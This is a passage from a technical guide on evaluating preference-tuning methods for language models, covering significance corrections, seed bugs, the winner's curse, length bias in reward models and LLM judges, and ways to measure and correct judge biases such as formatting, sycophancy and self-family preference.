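The verdict on ORPO also depends on which errors the team wants to avoid. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive among the 19 tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. With that limit set at 10%, ORPO and DPOP would count as better than DPO, and AlphaPO as worse. There is good reason to write down the main comparison before training, because a team that had planned to test only ORPO would have needed no correction and could have called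 the same 4.1-point lead significant.

### When different seeds give the same run

The standard deviations in the table are in doubt because of a bug Li discovered after the main experiments. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the training examples, uses seed 0 unless another is specified. Li's code didn't specify one, so runs with supposedly different seeds saw the same data in the same order and produced identical models. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds.

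Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods three times each at that size. DPO then scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. But for 12 of the 20 losses in the large comparison, the final training loss was still identical across all five seeds, yet the paper lists a non-zero standard deviation in accuracy for all 20. Identical models should get the same score, because they always output the most likely next token during evaluation. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear what those standard deviations measure.

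This could change the main result. DPO's standard deviation was 2.3 points in the large comparison but 0.6 in the repaired runs. If the true value is closer to 0.6, ORPO's lead would easily exceed the corrected threshold. Three runs are too few to be sure. However, IPO's worst score in the repaired runs (52.0%) was higher than DPO's best (49.6%), which is some evidence against the claim that no variant beats plain DPO.

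If two runs with different seeds have training losses that agree to the last digit, the seed has no effect. Comparing them takes about a minute.

### Rankings that reversed with model size

Li's other main finding is that the ranking of the methods reverses between small and large models. The last column counts a correct answer anywhere in the response, while the other columns count it only if it is in the expected format.

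| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 7 billion, any format |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With the strict format, nine of the ten pairs of methods change order, so Li's description of the reversal as complete is nearly right. But SimPO rises from last to first only with that format. When the grader accepts any format, SimPO ranks fourth of five at the larger size. SFT falls from first to last under both grading rules, so that finding is safer.

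The cause of this pattern is less certain than the pattern itself, because the smaller models had all their weights trained, while the 7-billion model used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Li tried both methods at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, but never trained all the weights at 7 billion, so LoRA might matter only in the larger model. The 7-billion runs also predate the seed repair.

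### Showing that two methods are equal

A claim that two methods perform equally well needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the team chooses a margin, the largest difference it would treat as unimportant. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a lead larger than the margin and one to rule out a deficit that large. At the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Krishnamachari recommends the stricter 95% interval. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which applies such tests to models shrunk to save memory, points out that a small enough evaluation cannot detect any difference, so failing to find one does not prove equivalence.

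Two methods can differ significantly and still pass an equivalence test. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared ratings of a small trained model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale, treating differences smaller than 0.25 points as too small to matter. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. It excludes zero, so the two models probably differ, but by less than 0.25 points.

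We can apply the test to Li's losses with a margin of 2 points, taking the published standard deviations at face value. The 90% interval for ORPO's lead is about 2.0 to 6.3 points, nearly all of it outside the margin. Even the hinge loss, whose average is within 0.1 points of DPO's, fails the test, with an interval of −2.7 to +2.9. If the two were equal, we would need about 23 runs of each for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points.

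### The best of ten

ORPO's lead is also weaker evidence because its score was the highest of 20. The highest score tends to reflect good luck as well as a good method, and statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. If ten variants are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score is expected to be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.9 for twenty variants. On AlpacaEval, with a standard error of 1.8 points, the best of ten equally good variants would be expected to lead their average by about 2.7 points, or by 1.9 points if they share the prompts and their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

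Real variants do differ, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement, when the team selects on fresh prompts, as

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, $h^2$ the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ the 1.5 for ten variants or 1.9 for twenty. If ten measured gains have a standard deviation of 2 points and half of the variance is real, the best one stands about 3 points above the average and overstates its true gain by 1.5.

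Selection can do harm even with a single candidate, if the team keeps a change only when it seems to help. If a change really lowers the score by one point and the measurement has a standard error of one point, the team will wrongly keep the change about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain will average half a point. A pipeline built through many such decisions can collect harmful components that each had a positive test result.

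Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the overstatement from scores that a leaderboard already has. For AlpacaEval 2, with 208 models, their method works like this:

1. Draw 412 of the 805 prompts at random, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all the models on this sample, and record how far the winner's score on it exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and average the excess.
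4. Multiply by $\sqrt{412/805}$, or about 0.72, because the full benchmark is less noisy than the sample, and subtract the result from the published top score.

This correction lowers the top score from 77.8 to 77.3 on AlpacaEval and from 86.8 to 82.9 on a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues chose the winner on a random half of each of 14 benchmarks and rescored it on the other half. The first score was too high by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.7. A team can use the method on its own variants if it has kept every variant's score on each prompt. The method corrects only for luck in the choice of prompts, and it can overcorrect when the real differences are about as large as the noise.

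Another approach applies once a team has narrowed its search for a good prompt or configuration to a shortlist. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, set aside a separate pool of test items and split it repeatedly, using one part to weight the shortlisted candidates and the other to score them. In their experiments on a general-knowledge test, this sometimes changed whether tuning appeared to beat the default prompt. But their weights count a candidate that scores 0.70 only 1.1 times as much as one that scores 0.60, so the result is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A team that will deploy only the best candidate needs a different number, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ.

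The winner's curse can also protect a team against false upgrades. If the baseline won an earlier selection, its score on the prompts used in that selection is too high, which makes it harder to beat there. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong scores on independent items, reusing those prompts doesn't raise the rate of false upgrades above its nominal level. The proof assumes that the team settled on the update without using the results on those prompts, so it doesn't cover most updates that developers design by studying the baseline's mistakes.

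The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of prompts, then score the winner and the baseline once on a fresh set that played no part in the choice. The new score has no selection bias. It is less precise if the fresh prompts come from the existing benchmark, since splitting AlpacaEval in half raises the standard error from 1.8 points to 2.5. If the team looks at the fresh set a second time and then changes the method again, that set becomes a selection set too.

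Testing on fresh prompts is enough to measure the particular model that won, but not the method that produced it. The winning run may also have had a lucky training seed, and the effect of that seed remains in the model's weights. To measure the method, the team has to retrain both the winner and the baseline with new seeds and leave the original winning run out of the average.

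## Separating response length from quality

A gain that survives new seeds and fresh prompts is real, but it may still come entirely from longer responses. Suppose a reward model gives every short answer 4 points and every long answer 6, whichever arm wrote it, and that training makes long answers more common:

| | Short answers | Long answers | Share of long answers | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
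| Before training | 4 | 6 | 20% | 4.4 |
| After training | 4 | 6 | 70% | 5.4 |

The mean score rises by a full point, yet no answer scores higher than one of the same length did before. We can't tell from these scores whether training has made the model more helpful or just wordier. The long answers may get 6 because they contain more of what users need, or because the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers regardless of content.

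### A reward for length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer responses. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with synthetic labels). Average response length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

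They sorted the responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the SFT model's average reward with the PPO model's in each bucket. The non-length reward gain is the weighted average of these differences,

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b w_b\,\bigl(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\bigr),$$

where $w_b$ is the share of all responses, from both models together, that fall in bucket $b$. In the invented example it is zero. If training had also raised both kinds of answer by 0.2, the mean would have risen by 1.2 and the non-length share would be 0.2/1.2, or 17%. The real figures were:

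| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

Stack's higher share may partly reflect a limit on response length. The SFT model was already close to that limit, so PPO had little room to gain by writing more.

The 2% figure is less precise than it looks because the two models' lengths barely overlapped on WebGPT and Stack. The shared buckets held mostly the SFT model's longest responses and the PPO model's shortest ones, which may be unusual in other ways. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for drifting from the SFT model, which kept WebGPT responses to about 120 tokens. The share of the WebGPT reward gain not explained by length rose to 15%, but the gain itself was only a quarter as large. Length accounts for most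 of the WebGPT gain in both versions.

These are the reward model's own scores, though, and a team usually claims a better win rate. To test that, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that uses only length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

On WebGPT the target $L$ was 156 tokens, so a response of 156 tokens earned 1 and a response of 78 earned 0.5. This is a sham reward in the sense used earlier, with a consistent preference but no information about quality. LLM judges then compared each model's responses with the SFT model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets:

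| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight SFT responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the two rewards are indistinguishable here, although the learned one could still be better by several points.

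The last column suggests that the judges weren't simply rewarding length. Picking the longest of eight SFT responses hardly helped on WebGPT or RLCD. On WebGPT, the model trained for length did better than this method even though its responses were shorter, so training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect the drift penalty, which discourages repetitive padding and may push the model towards more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, responses got longer but the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The experiment is better evidence about the reward models, which added little beyond what a preference for length already provided.

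The preference data explains some of the bias toward longer responses. Always choosing the longer response agrees with 55.7% of WebGPT's labels, and the reward model trained on those labels reached only 61.5%. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that preferred responses were not longer overall than rejected ones, the trained model's responses averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and beat the ordinary PPO model's in 57% of comparisons. Balancing the data did not work on RLCD, where the model won 44% of comparisons.

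Reward models can also favor shorter responses. One trained for harmlessness gave somewhat lower scores to longer responses (a correlation of about −0.3), presumably because refusals are short, and PPO with that reward didn't lengthen responses. A team working on safety should therefore check whether its own evaluation favors longer or shorter responses before correcting for length.

These models were small by current standards, but newer judges still tend to rank longer answers higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical evaluations, compared answers to the same question under the same judge, controlling for which model wrote them. On one dataset, answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places better, and 3 places better in some longer conversations.

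### How AlpacaEval adjusts the win rate

Buckets are of little use when the two arms rarely write responses of the same length. A regression can still give an estimate, by assuming a particular shape for the effect of length. In length-controlled AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\text{logistic}\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

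The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The three terms inside it are:

- **Model**, $\theta_m - \theta_b$: how much better the model does than the baseline in general.
- **Length**: the difference between the two responses' lengths, divided by its standard deviation $s$. The tanh function flattens out, so extra text matters less once a response is already much longer. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ gives the strength of the effect and is estimated separately for each model.
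- **Instruction**, $(\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x$: $\gamma_x$ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the other factor allows models to respond differently to that difficulty.

After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, Length-Controlled AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero, calculates the win probability for each instruction, and averages these probabilities to get the adjusted win rate. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, its responses are always one standard deviation longer, and the length coefficient $\phi$ is 1. Its raw win rate is logistic(tanh 1), or 68%. With the length term at zero, it is 50%.

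One way to test length control is to ask the same model for short and long answers and compare its win rates. For the GPT-4 model whose raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, the length-controlled range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Results for other models were more mixed. Mixtral's range shrank from 10.9 points to 0.7, but an older GPT-4's range went from 9.4–23.2% to 21.6–33.8%, which is nearly as wide in points, although the ratio of highest to lowest is much smaller. Some variation should remain, because a model asked to be brief may leave out something the user needed.

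Dubois and colleagues also found that the adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (*p* = 0.07). This is decent evidence that it improves the leaderboard as a whole, but weaker evidence that it improves a single comparison between two arms, where errors can't average out across other models.

A developer can also exploit the length adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's responses down to a few characters and left intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, so the adjusted win rate was 25.9%, compared with 3.7% unadjusted. The published version shrinks the length coefficient towards zero, which lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted one.

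### Which controls evaluations use in 2026

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, adds length to the regression that turns votes into scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post that LMSYS (2024) first published, describe the method. For each pair of responses it includes

$$\frac{\text{len}_A - \text{len}_B}{\text{len}_A + \text{len}_B},$$

along with similar terms for headers, bold text and lists. A gap of 20 tokens counts for 0.02 between responses of 500 and 520 tokens, and for 0.33 between responses of 20 and 40. Length had by far the largest effect of the style features. With the controls on, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

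The controls don't automatically carry over to other tasks. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that its search leaderboard returned to the plain regression as the default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses a fixed charge for length instead. A grader checks each response against a list of criteria, so a longer response has more chances to score. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a response of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses 2.99 points for every additional 500 characters, and a shorter one gains at the same rate. The effect on the ranking is large:

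| Model | Raw score | Mean length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |

One way to test the new ranking is to calculate the length penalty at which two models would tie. GPT-5.1 led GPT-5 by 1.1 points with responses 1,318 characters longer, so any penalty above about 0.4 points per 500 characters puts GPT-5 ahead. That reversal doesn't depend much on the exact rate. GPT-5.6 Sol would overtake GPT-5 at about 3.3 points per 500 characters, only slightly above the actual rate, so those two are too close to rank. On the harder HealthBench Professional, Sol leads GPT-5 with or without the adjustment, by 14.3 and 13.1 points respectively.

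NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives its main HealthBench results without length adjustment and claims the highest unadjusted score on HealthBench Hard among the models it compares. The lack of adjustment matters because OpenAI deducts 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character response would lose almost 16 points.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates the rate by prompting each model for different levels of verbosity and fitting a line through the resulting scores and lengths. This is better than relying on the lengths models produce by default, because the experimenter causes the variation. The benchmark also keeps the score at zero for any response with a safety-critical error, so a dangerous answer gets no credit for being short.

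### When the adjustment removes a real gain

Length is usually a mediator. Part of its effect on the verdict may come from the judge's bias, but part comes from the explanations, examples and warnings that take up the extra space. Setting the length term to zero removes both parts. If a new method's whole benefit is that the model now mentions a drug interaction it used to leave out, a length adjustment may well show no benefit.

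Prompt difficulty causes a separate problem. Suppose a judge pays no attention to length at all, and a new model does better than the baseline only on hard prompts, where it also writes more:

| Prompts | Extra length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | None | 50% |
| Hard half | One standard deviation | 70% |

The true win rate is 60%, and it would still be 60% at equal length. But because the model wins more where it writes more, a regression with only a model term and a length term attributes the entire difference to length and gives an adjusted win rate of 50%. AlpacaEval's instruction term helps if its difficulty estimates already identify the hard prompts. Those estimates are the same for every model, so they can miss a strength specific to the new model.

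Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this weakness in Arena's version. For example, working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer longer and better, and their regression can't separate the two effects. They hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

The regression also has to extrapolate if one arm always writes more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 responses requested in several word ranges with the model's standard responses, which averaged 364 words. Between the versions that averaged 708 and 913 words, the raw win rate fell from 71.2% to 67.0%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 54.3% to 36.2%. It's hard to believe that the longer version was 18 points worse at equal length. Both versions were so much longer than the baseline that the data probably provided little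 evidence about what would happen at zero length difference.

### Detail and padding

Hu and colleagues argue that length matters mainly because longer responses contain more information. They treat a response's quality as the sum of its "desirability", which includes correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and its "information mass", which they measure using entropy.

In their simplest experiment, they pasted the same GPT-4 response three times in a row. This tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate against the single copy fell below 50%. Responses they padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. Asking for a thorough answer raised the win rate, and asking for a concise one lowered it. So length alone did not explain the preferences of the judge, which was also GPT-4. However, the distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest, because the entropy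 measure rises steadily with word count. It kept rising between the 708-word and 913-word versions while the win rate fell.

To compare responses at equal length, Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca. It has five sets of GPT-4 reference answers, from under 200 words to 800–1,000, and sets each response against a reference from the same range. They also had 25 people in the technology industry vote on both kinds of comparison. These are the win rates for GPT-4 with three different prompts:

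| Prompt | People, standard reference | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

On the standard comparison, the length-controlled figures are much further from people's votes than the raw figures are, by up to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. But those voters saw responses of unequal length and could prefer more detail, whereas the length-controlled win rate estimates the result at equal length. The fifth column is the fairer test because it shows people's votes on responses of similar length. In all three rows, the length-controlled figure for GPT-4 is closer to those votes than the raw figure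 is.

That is only a partial defence. When Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B replaced GPT-4, the length-controlled figure was closer in three of six cases, and it overstated the concise versions of both models by around 20 points. In the last row of the table, the adjustment also clearly removed a real gain. The prompt for detailed, relevant and logical answers made no difference to the length-controlled score, but people preferred its answers 59% of the time even against references of similar length.

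The matched comparison is also imperfect because its length ranges are 200 words wide, so a very short answer can still be compared with a much longer reference.

Hu and colleagues then used AdapAlpaca to ask how much of DPO's benefit comes from length. They compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, which had lengthened the average response by about 80 words:

| Model size | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain with matched references | Share that remains |
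|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.7 | 3.2 | 68% |
| 13 billion | 6.5 | 5.1 | 79% |
| 70 billion | 8.3 | 7.0 | 84% |

Most of the gain remains, unlike the reward gain on WebGPT. The two results are compatible because they involve different training methods, data and measures. Here, each model's responses are matched in length with its reference, so the DPO model is often compared with a longer reference than the SFT model is. Comparing the two models' responses with each other at equal length would be a more direct test.

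### Choosing a remedy

The available remedies answer different questions:

| Remedy | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only pairs of similar length | The gain on prompts where both arms happened to write about the same amount | Few pairs, and not typical ones |
| Match the reference to each response | How good each response is for its length | The arms may face different references |
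| Give both arms the same length budget | The gain for a user who wants answers of that length | The limit may hurt one arm more |
| Regression | The gain if lengths were equal and the fitted formula were right | Removes useful detail, and may extrapolate |
| Fixed charge per character | The gain after paying a set price for length | Depends on the price |
| Report with and without control | The total gain, and the part that doesn't depend on length | Doesn't show whether the rest is detail or bias |

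Comparing only answers of similar length is the easiest method to understand, and a team can do it with results it already has. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a recipe for fine-tuning medical models, the fine-tuned OLMo-2-32B beat the original on 82.3% of all 516 questions and on 74.0% of those with answers of similar length, so most of its lead remained. The fine-tuned EuroLLM-22B's win rate fell from 59.0% to 45.5%, so it went from winning to losing. Four other comparisons had only 6 to 50 pairs of similar length. With 6 pairs, the standard error is about 20 points, which makes the check worthless. Even with many pairs, the result may not hold for other prompts, because the prompts that a wordy model answers briefly are probably simple.

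A length budget avoids this selection because it keeps every prompt. The team tells both arms to answer in, say, 200 to 400 words and has the judge compare the results. Capable models can follow such an instruction reasonably well. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for that range, its responses averaged 355 words. Repeating the comparison at two or three budgets would show whether a method helps only when the model can write longer responses. The team should check the actual lengths, since the new training may have made one arm worse at keeping to a limit. It should also avoid cutting responses off, which penalizes whichever arm puts its conclusion last.

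Imposing a length limit during training is a different experiment because it measures the combined effect of the method and the limit. The limit can also stop the method from working at all. When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward, training failed to improve the reward on two of their three datasets.

None of these remedies shows how much of the length effect is the judge's mistake. To measure that, the team needs human ratings of some of the same responses. It can then subtract the human score from the judge's score for each response and regress the difference on length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated ratings of short written requests. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores, because longer requests were often more polite, and at 0.56 with the judge's. For each standard deviation of length, the judge added 0.23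 rating points more than the human raters did. Removing only that excess would preserve the credit for useful detail, provided the human raters don't share the bias.

Even when responses are matched for length, the judge's accuracy can depend on the length chosen. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges on six datasets. On three of the datasets, accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer, but there was no consistent pattern overall. A team that matches its arms at 1,000 words may therefore be comparing them at a length where its judge is least reliable.

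Most papers can start with the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average response length for each arm, none of which requires new training. If both win rates favour the new method by similar amounts, length probably doesn't explain the gain. If the gain disappears after controlling for length, the team needs the length budget or the human ratings before it claims better answers. The team should also finish tuning the baseline before taking these measurements, since retuning can change the length of its responses.

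## Measuring and correcting judge bias

An LLM judge may favour one arm's responses for their formatting, flattery or resemblance to its own writing, even when both arms' responses are the same length. Like length bias, each of these biases distorts a comparison mainly when one arm's responses have more of the attribute than the other's.

### What judges favour

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of responses that deserved a tie. Some pairs had the same content, but one response used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and the other plain prose. In others, one response was a padded version of the other, with no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the markdown or longer version, minus the share on which it chose the other.

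| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

A judge's preference for markdown is an error only if people don't share it, so two annotators compared 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure has a standard error of up to 9 points because there were so few pairs. The judges near 97% clearly prefer markdown more than these two annotators did, but a judge at 73% may not.

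Soumik found that position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first, was at most 0.04, but measured it with pairs of identical responses. A judge that recognises identical responses as a tie may still be swayed by the order when responses differ. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used pairs of different responses and found that four older open-weight judges changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), however, reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 judges it tested. Randomising the order is still a simple precaution, because it stops position from favouring either arm on average.

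Recent papers disagree on how much length biases judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a verbosity bias in all five of its 2026 judges, while *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts. The second paper used a single judging prompt and one definition of the bias, and warns against generalising. A team therefore has to test its judge with the prompt it will use, rather than rely on a published figure.

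For alignment, a judge's bias toward flattery matters more than its bias toward formatting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one of five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. Three people voted on each of 100 response pairs per attribute. Models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. These judges could therefore favor a training method that made a model more sycophantic, even if people saw no improvement.

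The same study found that reward models' preferences were closest to people's on list structure, with about 15% disagreement. This seems to conflict with Soumik's result on markdown, but the two studies used different prompts, rewrites and people, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

In an earlier study, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues found that a judge could penalize factual errors lightly. They altered every response from one model and had GPT-4o mini judge it again on Arena-Hard. A sarcastic tone cut the model's score by 96%, shortening the responses cut it by 63%, and changing one important fact in each response cut it by only 13%. That is a small penalty for a serious error in every answer, although the comparison with sarcasm isn't exact because the sarcastic version altered whole responses and the factual error altered one statement.

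Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to score style, correctness, safety, completeness and conciseness separately. The style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999, and the correctness score at 0.88. I would put less weight on this result because the correlations are across a small set of models, and a model that is better overall tends to be better at most things.

### Judges that favour their own family

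Awuni and colleagues show that the obvious test for family bias, whether a judge gives its own family's responses a higher win rate than other families' responses, mostly measures how good the family is. Their Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses a 62.0% win rate and the other families' 46.0% on average, an apparent bias of 16 points. Their Yi judge gave Yi's responses 49.7% and the others' 50.1%, so it looked impartial. But judges from other families gave Qwen 54.4% and Yi 42.1%, so the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points relative to those judges. Across all four families, this bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

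Familiarity may partly explain the judge's bias toward responses from its own model family. The judge assigned each token of a same-family response about twice the probability it assigned a token of another family's response. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, but this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* made the same kind of comparison with eight 2026 models, which answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges had not seen the models' names, so hiding names does not prevent the bias. When the names were revealed for 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

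The measured bias also depends on whether a team compares scores or ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher, presumably because it marks all answers strictly. The study also has no completed review by doctors, so it can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol favors its own answers for real merits that the other seven judges miss.

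*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of frontier judges favouring their own model families. However, it checked whether judges assigned their own family a lower failure rate than other families, the same comparison that made the Yi judge look impartial.

When both arms start from the same base model, they are usually about equally related to the judge, so much of this bias should cancel. The bias can still favour one arm if that arm was trained on responses written by models in the judge's family.

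A common remedy for judge bias is to use a panel of judges from several companies. This dilutes any one judge's self-preference but doesn't remove errors that the judges share, so agreement among them can't replace human labels. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade 32 models' writing. The judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.99, but on individual responses the correlation was only 0.72. In one case, the judges gave scores above 9 out of 10 to a polished pitch for a for-profit school-tutoring company in China, a type of business that the government had banned in 2021.

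### Changing one attribute at a time

To test whether a judge rewards an attribute such as politeness, a team can have a language model rewrite each response to change only that attribute, then compare the judge's scores for the two versions. This is better than comparing the scores of polite and impolite responses, because the polite ones may also be longer or better informed. However, language models rarely change only what they are told to, so other differences may still affect the scores.

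In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the problem using an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then scored them with a reward model. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. When they asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. Judging by these two scores, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2 points.

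The remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back to start with "It was great", this time without typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have had their typos fixed, so the difference between them, zero, is the effect of the vowel alone. For a response $y$ that has the attribute, the estimate is

$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)),$$

where $R$ is the score, $\text{Re}(y,0)$ removes the attribute and $\text{Re}(\cdot,1)$ puts it back. Across the whole set of reviews, this estimate stayed near zero however many typos Reber and colleagues added, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further and further from zero.

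The proof that RATE works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted edits don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. Fixing typos meets the first assumption well. Length is harder, because lengthening a response tends to add information and shortening it tends to remove information. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites, but in their example, an answer about exercise that was supposed to be only wordier adds that people should do 30 minutes a day and that exercise lowers cortisol. A judge that preferred this version might be rewarding those details.

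A team can build its own audit on the same method:

1. Measure how the two arms' responses differ, for example in formatting, technical vocabulary or agreement with the user.
2. For each attribute that differs, take a sample of responses from both arms and make double-rewritten pairs.
3. Read some of the pairs to check that the content hasn't changed.
4. Run the judge on the pairs in random order, with the same prompt as in the real evaluation.
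5. Have people choose between the same pairs without knowing which attribute is under test. The amount by which the judge's preference exceeds theirs is the bias.

An audit may suggest a fix, such as stripping markdown from both arms' responses before judging. In Soumik's tests, asking the judge for step-by-step analysis only partly reduced markdown bias, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

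### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

An audit covers only the attributes the team thought of. If people label a sample of the responses, the team can correct for all of the judge's mistakes without knowing what caused them.

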